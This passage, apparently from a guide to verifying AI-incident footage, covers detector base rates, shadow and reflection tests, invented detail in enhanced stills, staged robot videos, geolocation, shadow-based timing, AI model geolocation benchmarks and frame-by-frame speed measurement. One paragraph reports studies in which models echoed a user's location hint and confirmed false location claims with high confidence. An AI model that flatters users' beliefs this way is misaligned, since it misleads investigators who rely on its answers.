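| 80% | 97% | 31% |

When fakes are rare, most flagged clips are false alarms. A clean result is only weak evidence that a clip is real when fakes are common, because almost a third of the unflagged clips in the last row are fake.

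The calculation is quicker with odds. A positive result multiplies the odds that a clip is generated by s/f, which is 9 for this detector, so odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4. The human reviewers in Liang and colleagues' study called 60.3 per cent of generated clips and 22.8 per cent of real clips "generated", so their multiplier is only 2.6. At a base rate of one in five, their verdict of "generated" would be right about 40 per cent of the time.

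A clip's genre gives a rough idea of how likely the clip is to be fake, though nobody knows the exact base rate. Lead Stories' *Prebunk* (2026) found that many recent videos of robots fighting in arenas were AI-generated, so a new one deserves more suspicion, before any test, than a dull video of two robotaxis touching in a car park. Fact-checkers' figures are a poor guide to the base rate because fact-checkers mostly examine clips that already look suspicious.

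Detectors often fail on the same clips, so a second positive result adds less evidence than the first. If two detectors with these error rates made their mistakes independently, positive results from both would multiply the odds by 81 and raise a 20 per cent probability to 95 per cent. When their errors overlap, the probability rises less.

### Shadows, reflections and other physical tests

A detector usually gives a score without reasons that others can check. Physical tests look for something in the picture that could not have happened in front of a camera.

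Light travels in straight lines, so a line drawn on the picture from the tip of a shadow through the matching point on the object must lead back to the light source. With a single lamp, all such lines meet at the lamp. Suppose a street lamp is 500 pixels from the left edge of a frame and 900 from the bottom, or (500, 900). A post has its top at (300, 500) and the tip of its shadow at (200, 300), and the line through these two points passes through the lamp. A robot in the same frame has its head at (600, 600) and the tip of its shadow at (520, 300). At the height of the lamp, the robot's line is at 680, 180 pixels too far to the right. If the ground is flat and there is no second lamp, the robot's shadow is wrong.

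In sunlight, the lines joining points on an object to the matching points on its shadow often meet outside the picture, and they may run parallel. The lines joining objects to their reflections in a flat window must likewise be parallel or meet at a single point.

Reviewers can check contacts and object permanence without geometry. A foot bearing weight should stay in place on the ground, and a table should move when something hits it, not before. Object permanence means that things continue to exist while out of sight. A cyclist who passes behind a van should come out the other side with the same bicycle, and a crowd should not gain or lose people who had no way in or out.

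All these tests can produce false alarms. Sloping ground bends shadows, multiple street lamps cast them in different directions, and the edge of a soft shadow may be uncertain by dozens of pixels. Compression blurs small objects together, and missing frames make objects appear to jump. Passing the tests is also weak evidence that footage is real, because a generator that starts from a real photograph begins with correct shadows.

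In September 2026 another *Prebunk* from Lead Stories (2026) examined a series of videos in which police chase a humanoid robot in a blue hospital gown through a city. Many had television-style news overlays, and some imitated helicopter footage. One caption read, "This isn't staged. This isn't a demo." Errors in the lettering within the scenes showed that some of the videos were generated. A road marking read "ARECN", with the R upside down, and a corner shop was called "Policeice".

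The robots' movements were much more convincing. Lead Stories suggests the makers may have used video-to-video generation, in which software takes real footage, such as a film of a parkour athlete, and replaces the person with another figure that makes the same movements. If so, a test of how the robot runs and lands could find nothing wrong, because a person really made those movements. Lettering may not remain a reliable clue as generators improve. But a real police chase through a busy city centre should leave witnesses, other people's videos and police records. If a thorough search finds none of these, their absence is stronger evidence against the video than a misspelt sign.

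Sometimes the uploader has already labelled the footage as fictional. In February 2026, X users shared a video of humanoid robots practising with machine guns in the mountains, with a caption attributing them to the Chinese manufacturer Unitree. The fact-checking site BOOM searched for key frames and found the same video on the Chinese platform Bilibili, with a notice in red text, missing from the X copy, that described the shooting scenes as fictional. *Fact check* (Steinwehr, 2026) also identified the video as AI-generated.

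### Why "enhanced" frames contain invented detail

When a genuine frame is too small or blurred to show a face or number plate, people often ask an AI tool to sharpen it. The tool can't recover detail that the camera didn't record. Each pixel in a small picture is roughly an average of the light from part of the scene, and many different scenes have the same average. For example, brightness values of 200, 200, 40 and 40 average 120, as do 40, 200, 40 and 200, or four values of 120.

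Suppose a face covers 20 by 20 pixels and software enlarges it to 80 by 80. The camera supplied 400 brightness values and the new picture has 6,400, so the software must fill in at least 6,000. A simple program does this by blending neighbouring pixels, which makes the picture look soft. An AI enhancer adds detail that was common in its training pictures, so the result looks sharp and convincing even when it shows the wrong digits on a number plate or a face that belongs to no real person.

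AI enhancement distorted images of two fatal shootings by federal immigration officers in Minneapolis in January 2026. After Renee Good was shot on 7 January, social media users circulated stills in which AI had replaced the masked officer's covering with a complete face. The software had invented the lower half, which the camera had not recorded, and some users then accused men who had nothing to do with the shooting. After Alex Pretti was shot on 24 January, an AI-enhanced still circulated in which one of the officers had no head, and a US senator displayed it on the Senate floor.

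The underlying footage of both shootings was genuine, so the altered stills are not a reason to dismiss the events. Investigators should go back to the original frames and treat any detail that exists only in the enhanced version as invented. Brightening a frame or enlarging it by simple blending is safer, because neither adds objects. Combining several neighbouring frames can recover some real detail, because each frame samples the scene at slightly different points, but an AI tool working from a single still lacks this information.

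### Staged robots

Staging depends on what the people involved knew and intended, which the pixels don't show. Investigators therefore check whether the account regularly posts stunts, whether the camera was pointing at the right spot before the incident, whether other takes exist, and who gains from the attention. They also question the people in the footage, the robot's owner and the manufacturer.

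In early July 2026, a video from Indonesia showed a humanoid robot hitting people with kung fu moves. Саможнев (2026), in *В Индонезии робот приемом кунг-фу ударил инструктора*, reported that the video had more than 13 million views on TikTok and presented it as another case of a humanoid getting out of control. Three days later, Oláh (2026) wrote in the headline *Videón, ahogy dolgozókra támad egy humanoid robot, azonban kiderült egy kis turpisság* that a little trick had come to light.

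The robot appears to have been performing moves its developers had programmed. Serince (2026), in *Endonezya'da 'Kung Fu' yapan insansı robot önüne geleni dövdü*, identifies it as "Joko Prabuwesi", which its developers promote as a social media influencer. In this account, they had loaded kung fu moves into its software for a public trial of its balance and reflexes, and it accidentally hit people who wanted to try out the moves. Unnamed officials cited in Dunya News' *Humanoid robot's martial arts display goes viral in Indonesia* (2026) said that the robot had not malfunctioned and that its programmed behaviour was part of a project on emergencies and unusual situations.

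These accounts all describe the moves as programmed, which undermines the claim that the robot was out of control. They differ on the purpose of the exercise and on whether the victims were an instructor, volunteers or office workers. They also don't establish whether the people in the video expected the blows. If they did, the attack was staged; otherwise, the clip may show a planned demonstration that went wrong, and programmed blows can still injure someone. The developers' interest in publicity makes staging more plausible but doesn't prove it. Whether anyone was controlling the robot remotely is a separate question.

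Even less evidence is available for a clip from Sichuan, China, that spread in mid-June 2026. It shows a humanoid robot on a pavement with its hands together, beside a tray and a QR code, as if begging for money to recharge its battery. Ubergizmo's *Viral Humanoid Robot Begging in China* (2026) examined the clip in August and concluded that it was probably a stunt. Several reports had identified the robot as a Unitree G1, a model that sells from $13,500 and runs for about two hours on a charge, but Unitree had not confirmed the identification. Ubergizmo could not establish the exact location, the organiser, or whether the QR code accepted payments.

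Somebody must have put out the tray and the code, so at least part of the scene was arranged. This is a better argument for a stunt than the lack of evidence for a breakdown, which is not by itself evidence of staging. The robot could still have been short of power, although any motorised movement in the clip would rule out a completely empty battery. The evidence supports little more than "apparently staged, organiser unknown".

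### Genuine footage dismissed as AI

People also reject real recordings, as the reviewers in Liang and colleagues' study often did. Lead Stories' *Health in July 2026* (2026) lists a fact check of a video of a Florida student, which was real police footage although people had called it fake, AI-generated or staged.

In AI incidents, dismissing real footage as fake can benefit the company whose machine caused the harm. A strange event may look fake because few people have seen anything like it. In June 2026, a video showed a humanoid robot suddenly kicking a child at a public event. PCWPlus judged the video real from the information available in *Ez a humanoid robot nem olvasott Asimovot, úgyhogy gyomorszájon rúgott egy kisgyereket*, while acknowledging that no video is certain to be real any more.

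Labelling footage "AI-generated" requires positive evidence, such as a watermark match, an earlier upload that the maker labelled as fiction, or a physical error too large for compression to have caused. A detector's score or a feeling that the movement looks wrong is not enough. Labelling footage "genuine" also requires evidence. A second recording from another angle is among the best, because a forger would have to make both versions agree in every visible detail. Without such evidence either way, the accurate label is "unverified".

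## Establishing where and when a clip was filmed

The caption on a genuine clip may give the wrong place or date, as with the Phoenix car park video that people shared as a Tesla crash in Austin. Geolocation means working out where an image or video was recorded from what it shows, and chronolocation means working out when. In AI incidents, both also help investigators find other records. Once they know the street and hour, they know which police force to call, which shops may have camera footage, and which entry to look for in a regulator's crash reports.

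Geolocation normally comes first, because weather archives, old street images and the position of the sun can help date a clip only once its location is known. The European Broadcasting Union's training guide *Mastering video verification and chronolocation for investigative journalism* calls geolocation the prerequisite for chronolocation.

### Narrowing down the region

Investigators start by ruling places out. Few clues are decisive alone, but each one removes part of the map.

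| Clue | What it can narrow down | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Language, script and phone numbers on signs | Country, and sometimes the city from a dialling code | Tourist areas and chain shops often use foreign languages |
| Side of the road, line colours, sign shapes | A group of countries | Mirrored copies swap the sides |
| Number plates | Country, state or province | Cars travel |
| Trees, soil, snow | Climate and season | Streets and parks contain imported plants |
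| Hills, towers and other parts of the skyline | City, and the direction of the camera | A zoom lens makes distant objects look close |
| A robotaxi's model, sensors and markings | The cities where the company operates | Companies also test cars elsewhere |

The last row is particularly useful in AI incidents because a robotaxi company usually serves a limited number of cities and publishes a map of each service area, whereas an ordinary car could be almost anywhere in a country.

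Next, the investigator searches the remaining area for an unusual combination of features. They can search OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit, for one kind of object near another, such as every railway bridge within 100 metres of a fire station, then use street-level images to sort the results. It is often quickest to start by testing the place named in the caption, as long as the investigator is prepared to reject it.

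### Matching the place and locating the camera

A candidate location becomes a match when several independent, fixed features agree with dated reference images. Good features include the spacing of windows, the shape of a kerb, the positions of poles and the outline of a hill. Parked cars, awnings and posters are poor ones because they move or change. The features must also appear in the right left-to-right order and at plausible distances from one another.

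A match between a clip and a place is stronger evidence when few other places would fit equally well. Suppose a city has 4,000 junctions, with a petrol station at one in 50, a pizza shop at one in 40, and a lane that ends just before a crossing at one in 25. If these features occur independently, about two junctions will have both businesses (4,000 ÷ 50 ÷ 40), but the expected number with all three features by chance is only 0.08. A junction that matches on all three is therefore probably the right one. The chance of a coincidence is somewhat higher than this suggests, because petrol stations and pizza shops tend to cluster on the same busy roads. Ten matching windows on one façade count as little more than one feature, because a developer may have built the same block twice.

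A single contradiction can outweigh several matches. If a church tower should be visible from the supposed position and isn't, the place is wrong unless something explains the tower's absence, such as a demolition or a newer building blocking the view. Reference images can also be out of date. OSINT-FR's *GEOINT*, a case study of a strike in Ukraine, warns that many Google Maps images of the country no longer match what is there.

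The investigator can then work out where the camera was. If a near object hides part of a far one, the camera must have been on the straight line through both. A second pair of aligned objects gives a second line, and the camera was where the lines cross.

A map might give positions in metres east and north of a manhole cover. In the clip, a lamp post at (20, 30) lines up with a church tower at (60, 110). The line through them runs two metres north for every metre east, so it passes through (5, 0). The corner of a shop at (−10, 20) lines up with a chimney at (−40, 60), and that line also passes through (5, 0). The person filming was therefore standing about five metres east of the manhole cover.

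Pairs work best when one object is far behind the other. The tower is about 89 metres behind the lamp post, so a one-metre error in the lamp post's mapped position moves the line by about 1.4 metres at the camera. If the second object were only 10 metres behind the lamp post, the same error would move the line by more than four metres. The camera's position determines what the person filming could see, and later measurements of distance and speed depend on it.

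### Setting the earliest and latest time

The event happened no later than the earliest copy of the clip and no earlier than anything in the picture with a known starting date, such as a new building, a freshly painted lane, a campaign poster or a software version on a screen.

Investigators compare the scene with dated satellite and street-level images, roadworks permits and weather archives. OSINT-FR's case study uses Ventusky for past weather and E-O Browser for free satellite images. Weather records are better for ruling out dates than for identifying one, because many days have similar weather. The archived data also often come from a station or grid square several kilometres away, so they may miss a local shower.

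Suppose a clip shows a delivery robot knocking over a cyclist on a pedestrian crossing in a town at 40 degrees north. The earliest copy appeared on the evening of 18 April. A satellite image from 2 April shows no crossing and one from 12 April shows the new paint, so the event happened between 2 and 18 April. The second image doesn't narrow the window, because the crew could have painted the crossing on any day between the two images. A council permit shows that the work finished on 10 April, which moves the start of the window to that date. The road in the clip is dry under a clear sky, and the weather archive has clear days only from 15 to 17 April, which leaves three possible days. The investigator can then use the sun's position to find the hour.

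### Calculating the time from a shadow

A 1.8-metre post beside the crossing casts a 3.1-metre shadow on level ground. The post and its shadow form two sides of a right-angled triangle, so the tangent of the sun's elevation is 1.8 ÷ 3.1, or 0.58, and the elevation is about 30 degrees. The elevation depends only on the ratio of height to shadow, so the post's real height doesn't matter.

The elevation depends on the place, date and time through this formula:

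sin a = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H

- a is the sun's elevation, its angle above the horizon.
- φ is the latitude, which is negative south of the equator.
- δ is the sun's declination, the latitude at which the sun passes directly overhead that day. It goes from about +23.4 degrees in June to −23.4 degrees in December and is zero at the equinoxes.
- H is the hour angle. It is zero at solar noon, when the sun is highest, and changes by 15 degrees an hour. Morning values are negative.

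Rearranging the formula gives cos H = (sin a − sin φ sin δ) ÷ (cos φ cos δ). In mid-April the declination is about 10 degrees. At a latitude of 40 degrees, cos H is (0.502 − 0.112) ÷ 0.754, or 0.518, so H is 58.8 degrees, which is 3 hours and 55 minutes at 15 degrees per hour.

There are two possible times because H and −H have the same cosine. The sun reaches 30 degrees at 8:05 solar time on its way up and again at 15:55 on its way down. The direction of the shadow shows which time is right. In the morning it would point slightly north of west, and in the afternoon slightly north of east. If the map shows the shadow pointing towards the east side of the street, the robot hit the cyclist in the afternoon.

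Solar time differs from clock time. If the town is 5 degrees west of the meridian that sets its time zone, solar time there is 20 minutes behind standard time, and summer time adds another hour to the difference, so 15:55 solar time is 17:15 on the clock. The equation of time is a further correction, close to zero in mid-April but about 16 minutes in early November. The free website SunCalc makes these conversions. Bellingcat's *Suncalc* explains that the user enters a place, date, time and object height, and the site calculates the sun's position and the shadow's length and direction.

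An error of 0.2 metres in the shadow changes the result as follows.

| Measured shadow | Sun's elevation | Morning, solar time | Afternoon, solar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 m | 31.8° | 8:14 | 15:46 |
| 3.1 m | 30.1° | 8:05 | 15:55 |
| 3.3 m | 28.6° | 7:57 | 16:03 |

The answer changes by eight or nine minutes. A one-day error in the date changes it by only about a minute, so a three-day window was good enough.

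Near noon, the same error changes the estimated time much more. At solar noon on this date the post's shadow would be 1.04 metres long, and an hour later it would be only 0.12 metres longer. Measuring the noon shadow 0.2 metres too long would put the time 77 minutes before or after noon. Direction is a better guide than length at that time of day, because the shadow turns by about 28 degrees in the hour after noon.

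Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken?* (2021) sets four conditions for the method. Investigators need to know the place and date, the object and its shadow should be roughly at right angles to the camera, the ground should be level, and the lens should not distort the picture much. Sloping ground often causes errors. If the street in the example sloped down three degrees in the direction of the shadow, the shadow would be about 0.3 metres longer and the calculated time would be off by 12 minutes.

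The camera angle can also cause errors, because a shadow that points towards or away from the camera looks too short in the picture. Cylab's *Shadow analysis #2* describes the error from measuring such lengths in pixels. When the shadow's tip falls beside something identifiable, such as a paving joint, the investigator can measure its length on a map instead. The shadow's direction is also easier to measure on a map. In Cylab's *Shadow analysis #1*, the analyst drew the shadow's line in Google Earth and took the opposite direction as the sun's bearing.

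In Bellingcat's first example, the method dated a photograph from Jerusalem to 9:37 am, while the camera had recorded 9:43. In the second, it dated a video still from Yemen to 4:14 pm. Bellingcat had no camera record to check this against, so it tested how much the ratio of shadow length to height would change 15 minutes either way. The ratio was 1.51 at 3:59 pm, 1.74 at 4:14 pm and 2.02 at 4:29 pm. These differences are large enough to measure, and Bellingcat recommends reporting a window of time, such as 3:59 to 4:29 pm, instead of an exact minute.

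Shadows can't always determine the date, because the sun follows nearly the same path in late August as in mid-April. Even a perfect measurement of a shadow's length and direction would fit both. But shadows can show that a caption is false if the claimed place and time would produce a quite different shadow. Li and colleagues automated this check in 2018. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that the 2018 method flagged 91.5 per cent of photographs with falsified times or places.

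### What AI models can add

Multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text, can suggest a location within seconds. In June 2025 Bellingcat tested 20 models on 25 of its own holiday photographs and compared the results with those from Google Lens, an image search tool. A few ChatGPT models did slightly better than Lens and the others did worse, according to The Map Room's *AI Chatbots and Geolocation* (2025).

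Bellingcat repeated the trial two months later with 24 models, dropping five photographs it had already published and scoring each answer from 0 to 10. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Google's AI Mode came first, while GPT-5 did considerably worse than o4-mini-high, the earlier OpenAI model that had won in June.

One photograph showed a hotel and a Ferris wheel on the beach at Noordwijk in the Netherlands. Most of the older models recognised the country but chose Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel. The GPT-5 versions chose France, and only AI Mode named Noordwijk. Matching the photograph against Scheveningen would have ruled it out, because Scheveningen's wheel stands on a pier and the one in the photograph stood behind dunes.

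Newer models are much better at locating photographs. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) tested Anthropic's models and others on 6,000 Flickr photographs, without search tools or metadata. Claude Mythos Preview had a median error of 37 kilometres, and 23.7 per cent of its answers were within one kilometre. In earlier research, the strongest players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from street images, had a median error of 151 kilometres, though with different pictures. Some models still made the same kind of mistake as at Noordwijk. Two of them connected a pub in Cape Town with a better-known New Zealand pub called the Stags Head. One answered Wellington, and the other answered Melbourne, in Australia.

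*GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models that could turn, zoom and move through Google Street View. On 42 rounds from GeoGuessr's world finals, the best model's average score corresponded to an error of 207 kilometres, compared with 70 for the better of the two finalists in each round. But the players had one minute and a map, while the models had up to 40 steps and no map. In a separate part of the test that is more relevant to incidents, the five models best at naming places got the country right in 82 to 89 per cent of cases but the street in only 27 to 45 per cent.

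Results also vary greatly with the pictures. *From Pixels to Places* (2025) found a median error of only 4.2 kilometres for Gemini 2.5 Pro on one of its image sets. For *TimeSpot*, Wasi, Ridoy and colleagues (2026) chose photographs with few landmarks and little text.

| Test | Pictures | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| *From Pixels to Places* | One of its image sets | Median error of 4.2 km |
| Anthropic | 6,000 Flickr photographs | Median error of 37 km |
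| Mao and colleagues | 42 championship rounds in Street View | Average score equivalent to 207 km |
| Wasi and colleagues | 1,455 photographs from 80 countries | Right country in 78% of cases, but a median error of 893 km |

The tests also used different models, so the pictures don't explain the whole range of results. Still, an investigator with a clip of a bare country road should expect far worse results than the headline figures. The models Wasi and colleagues tested were even weaker on time, with at most 34 per cent accuracy for the time of day.

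How accurately AI models locate images also varies by region. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 810 images, some of them stills from geolocation videos. Models scored up to 42.7 per cent higher on stills from YouTube, mostly of Europe and America, than on stills from the Chinese platform Bilibili. Web search helped when an image contained plenty of clues, but could make answers worse when it didn't.

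A model may also repeat what the user already believes. Zhang and Wang gave five models street photographs from 30 cities, each with a true but imprecise hint, such as "I took this photo near" followed by the name of a place up to six kilometres away. When the photograph contained few clues to its location and the hint was within three kilometres, the typical answer was exactly as far from the true location as the hint was, as would happen if the models repeated the hint.

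In a second test, Zhang and Wang asked the models whether a photograph was taken within 150 metres of a named place. The models accepted 70 per cent of the true claims and 38 per cent of the false ones, so a "yes" multiplied the odds that a claim was true by only about 1.9. They reported confidence of at least 0.8 in 84 per cent of their false confirmations, although Claude Opus 5 was usually less confident when it was wrong. For an investigator, asking a model whether an image shows Stead Boulevard is therefore much worse than asking where it could have been taken.

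False metadata doesn't always sway a model's guess about location the way a hint can. Willison (2025) describes a test in which a GeoGuessr player planted coordinates for Bangkok in the metadata of a photograph of the Andes. OpenAI's o3 read the coordinates but rejected them because they didn't match the scenery.

The safest way to use a model is to leave out the caption and ask for several possible locations and the visible clue that supports each one. The investigator then checks every candidate against maps and street images, looking especially for a fixed feature that doesn't fit. Eliot Higgins of Bellingcat, quoted in another post by Willison (2025), compares the models to an electric whisk that does the same job faster, but says "you've got to check if your peaks are stiff". If two models agree, they may have made the same mistake, as most of them did over the Ferris wheel.

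### The Cybertruck in Reno

On 9 February 2025, Jonathan Challinger, a software developer from Florida, posted a photograph on X of his Tesla Cybertruck wrecked against a light pole. He wrote that it had crashed while using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver assistance software. Fortune reported that the post had 2 million views and that the photograph was undated.

Challinger said in a later reply, reported by The Drive, that the crash happened on Stead Boulevard in north-west Reno, Nevada, where the far right lane merges into the next one. Our Town Reno (2025), a local news site, identified a Chevron petrol station and a Little Caesars pizza shop in the photograph and found both on that road. It also described arrows directing traffic into a narrower road just before a crosswalk, beside Stead Elementary School. Fortune found that the road layout matched Google Maps and Street View.

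Both businesses are large chains, so a Chevron near a Little Caesars is useful for a search but far from unique. The road layout makes the match much stronger. Our Town Reno gives the position as 39.623880, −119.882032. Six decimal places of latitude imply a precision of about 11 centimetres. These clues support far less precision than that, so "Stead Boulevard, beside the school" fits the evidence better.

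The date was harder to establish. The long number in the post's web address corresponds to a posting time of 11:11 UTC on 9 February, or 3:11 am in Reno, so the crash happened before then. But Challinger had written in early January, after crashing his Cybertruck, that it "crumples just fine", so the photograph in the February post could have been from that earlier crash. However, he said the car was running version 13.2.4 of the software, which Tesla released widely only about a week after the January comment. This points to a later crash, if he named the version correctly and had not received it early.

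Reno police then told Fortune that a driver named Challinger had been in a crash on 6 February. They gave no further details because their report was not finished. The surname and city match, and the post appeared three days later, so the police were very likely describing the crash in the photograph. The January comment remains unexplained, and the match doesn't show whether the driver assistance was engaged.

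Later accounts made the date unclear again. Reuters' *Cybertruck crash raises alarm bells about Tesla's self-driving software* (2025), first published on 13 February, placed the crash "this week". OECD's *Tesla Cybertruck FSD Malfunction Leads to Crash* (2025) gives the date as 11 February. Anyone who relied on either would search the wrong days of the police log. Challinger deleted the post, according to a Reno Gazette-Journal article in the AI Incident Database, so its web address and posting time survive only because others had saved or embedded it.

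### The "electric Ford malfunction"

In August 2025 a passing motorist's TikTok video showed a green Ford Mustang Mach-E scraping along a motorway wall while its driver appeared to pray. The Ford then hit a small red car and flipped it. A viral caption said the electric Ford had malfunctioned, leaving the driver with "no option but to pray". The Autopian's *That Mustang Mach-E Crash Video Probably Isn’t What You Think It Is* mentions a dozen other videos that blamed an autopilot or urged people to sue Ford.

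The road was US-101 in San Carlos, California, near the Holly Street overcrossing. The California Highway Patrol's Redwood City office covers that area and had already investigated the crash. According to its statement, the office sent officers there at about 1:08 pm on 13 August after a green Ford Mach-E and a red Mitsubishi Mirage crashed. The officers determined that the Ford "was not operating in autonomous mode" and arrested its driver on suspicion of driving under the influence.

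The road, vehicle models and colours all match, and the statement refers directly to the video, so there is little doubt that the statement and the video concern the same crash. The direction of the shadows relative to the motorway would be a much better check on the time than their length. The sun is highest in San Carlos at about 1:14 pm on that date, so shadow length hardly changes around the time of the crash.

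The official account undermines the caption but doesn't rule out every fault in the car. It describes a preliminary investigation, and the offence can involve drugs as well as alcohol. Fact Crescendo's *Ford Mustang Mach-E Crash Video Does Not Show Technical Failure* (2025) went further and concluded that the driver had caused the crash and that the car had no technical failure. The Autopian argued that the brakes should have worked even if the car was trying to accelerate, but allowed that the car might have had a problem and the driver panicked. Ford told Carscoops that it was still investigating.

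The statement also describes the Ford hitting the Mirage and then the wall, but the video shows it scraping the wall first. The Ford may have hit the wall twice, or the police may have simplified the order. An investigator would have to go through the video frame by frame to find out.

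## Measuring motion and order of events from video frames

Frame analysis means examining a video frame by frame to establish order, timing, distance and speed. Errors in the video's timing or in the investigator's knowledge of the scene's geometry cause errors in the results, so the investigator needs to check both before measuring speed.

### What a video file records

A video file contains a series of still pictures, each usually with a presentation timestamp that sets when the player displays it. At 30 frames per second, the frames are 33 milliseconds apart. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) moves 67 centimetres in that time.

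The time between frames often varies. Many phones and security recorders change the frame rate, for example in dim light, and an overloaded recorder may drop frames. Software may also repeat frames. For example, a platform that converts a video from 25 to 30 frames per second may show every fifth frame twice, which makes a moving car seem to stop for an instant five times a second.

A video's actual frame rate can differ from the rate in the recorder's settings. Kokalarov, Georgiev and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible Videogrammetric Methodology for Kinematic Reconstruction of Road Accidents*, analysed security footage of a collision between a car and a motorcycle at a nominal 15 frames per second. Dividing the number of frames by the recording's stated length of 18 minutes gave 14.93 frames per second for the main camera and 14.08 for a second one. These are averages, so they don't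 show whether frames were missing in the seconds being analysed.

The pictures have their own distortions:

- Most phone cameras have a rolling shutter, which records a picture row by row. If this takes 20 milliseconds, a car moving at 20 metres per second travels 40 centimetres between the first row and the last, so upright edges lean.
- Each frame collects light for a certain time, the exposure. At night this may be a thirtieth of a second, long enough to smear the same car across 67 centimetres. A short exposure can cause a different error, because many LED lamps flicker too fast for the eye, and a traffic light that was on may look dark in some frames.
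- Compression saves space by storing a complete picture only now and then, with the changes in between. A small, dim object may blur into the road or appear several frames late.

### Building a frame log

A frame log is a table listing each frame's number, timestamp and visible content. The investigator starts from the best copy available and extracts the timestamps with a free program such as FFprobe. For N frames, the average frame rate is (N − 1) divided by the time between the first and last timestamps, because N frames have N − 1 gaps between them. The investigator also checks for irregular gaps and compares neighbouring frames to find duplicates.

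This extract is from an invented log of a robotaxi hitting a cyclist.

| Frame | Timestamp | Gap since previous frame | First visible in this frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142 | 4.733 s | 0.033 s | Front tyre reaches the first lane mark |
| 160 | 5.333 s | 0.033 s | Front tyre reaches the second lane mark |
| 171 | 5.700 s | 0.033 s | Brake lights are on |
| 172 | 5.733 s | 0.033 s | Bicycle's front wheel is in the lane |
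| 173 | 5.833 s | 0.100 s | Car and bicycle are touching |

An event happened after the last frame that does not show it and no later than the first frame that does. The brake lights came on between 5.667 and 5.700 seconds, and the bicycle entered the lane between 5.700 and 5.733 seconds. The lights therefore came on first, by up to 67 milliseconds. If both had first appeared in the same frame, the video could not establish their order.

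The last gap is three times the usual length, so two frames are probably missing. Contact happened during that tenth of a second, in which a car at 20 metres per second travels two metres. Someone who counted frames without checking the timestamps would miss the longer gap.

Timestamps can also be wrong throughout a file, because an uploader may have slowed the clip or filmed it from a screen. An analyst can check the playback speed by timing a falling object. A bag dropped from 1.2 metres takes about 0.49 seconds to reach the ground, or 15 frames at 30 frames per second. If it takes 30 frames, the clip is probably running at half speed.

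A security recording may contain several sources of time. For *ForeSpeed* (2026), Iuliani, Sawyer and colleagues recorded vehicles with six security cameras, and the files from one recorder contained presentation timestamps, the manufacturer's own timing data and a clock printed on the picture. They recommend checking a recorder against an outside reference where possible, such as a board of lights that switch on in a known sequence. In earlier tests they cite, timestamps differed from such a board by an average of about 3 milliseconds over a second.

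### Synchronising several videos

Two videos of the same incident can fill each other's gaps once they share a timeline. The investigator finds a brief event that both recorded, such as a camera flash, a traffic light changing or a car horn, and subtracts one timestamp from the other to get the offset between the videos.

Suppose a traffic light turns green at 12.40 seconds in video A and 3.07 seconds in video B. Adding 9.33 seconds to every time in B puts the two videos on the same timeline. Checking whether their clocks run at the same rate requires a second shared event. The same light turns red at 42.40 seconds in A and 33.10 seconds in B, a difference of 9.30 seconds. The two offsets agree to within about a frame, so the clocks run at nearly the same rate.

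A flash is the best visual signal for aligning videos because it reaches every camera almost at once and often lasts for only one frame. With a rolling shutter, it may light only part of a frame, which narrows its timing further. Movement is less precise because the moment a wheel passes a post or a foot touches the ground may take several frames to identify.

Audio has much finer timing than video, typically 48,000 samples a second, but sound travels at only about 343 metres per second. If one phone is 10 metres from a car horn and another is 79 metres away, the second records it 0.20 seconds later, or six frames at 30 frames per second. The investigator can correct for this after working out where each person was standing. It also helps to check that the sound matches the picture within each file, for example by comparing the frame in which a door slams shut with the sound of the slam.

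Aligning videos by frame number is risky because their frame rates may differ. In the case Kokalarov and colleagues studied, the documentation gave an offset of 82 frames between the two cameras. If the average rates of 14.93 and 14.08 frames per second were right, the frame numbers would drift apart by about 51 a minute, so an offset that was correct at the collision would soon be wrong. They used the second recording only to support the general order of events.

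### Calculating speed and its error

Average speed is v = d × f / n, where d is the distance travelled, f is the number of frames per second and n is the number of frame intervals. In the invented log, the lane marks are 12 metres apart, the video runs at 30 frames per second and the front tyre takes 18 intervals to travel between the marks. The speed is therefore 12 × 30 / 18, or 20 metres per second. Counting both the first and last frames would give 19 instead of 18, and a speed of 18.9 metres per second.

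The distance might be wrong by 0.3 metres (2.5 per cent) and the count by one frame (5.6 per cent). If these errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 6.1 per cent. The speed is then 20 ± 1.2 metres per second, or roughly 68 to 76 km/h. Iuliani and colleagues more cautiously add the percentages, which gives an error of 8.1 per cent, or 1.6 metres per second.

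Measuring over a longer stretch is the easiest way to reduce the uncertainty. With the same errors over 48 metres and 72 intervals, the uncertainty falls to about 0.3 metres per second. However, the result is an average, so it could hide hard braking at the end of the stretch.

Real footage from a 2023 Netherlands Forensic Institute exercise shows the benefit of measuring over a longer path. Examiners had a high-resolution video, at 15 frames per second, of a car whose actual speed was 81 km/h. Iuliani and colleagues report these results for one of their two measurements.

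| Frame intervals used | Estimated speed | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0 km/h | ± 26.0 km/h |
| 2 | 82.6 km/h | ± 14.1 km/h |
| 3 | 83.0 km/h | ± 10.3 km/h |
| 4 | 82.5 km/h | ± 8.6 km/h |

The estimate was close even with one interval, but an examiner who didn't know the true speed could not have relied on it.

In their own, larger test, they filmed a pickup truck passing 14 times at about 30 miles per hour and exported the recordings in various formats, which produced 322 videos. In 269 of these, an expert could see where the tyres met the road throughout the measured path. The average error was 1.25 miles per hour, and the true speed fell within the stated range in 255 cases (95 per cent).

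The speed range depended on the camera's angle, averaging ± 3.2 miles per hour when the truck crossed the picture nearly side-on and ± 8.3 when it drove towards or away from the camera. The narrower range contained the true speed 89 per cent of the time, and the wider one 98 per cent. Twelve of the 14 failures came from one camera that had high (4K) resolution but recorded only seven frames per second.

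These figures are close to a best case for a viral clip. The researchers had original files, fixed cameras and measurements from the road, and only one person made the estimates. They work for Amped Software, which sells the program they tested, but they published the videos so others can repeat the work.

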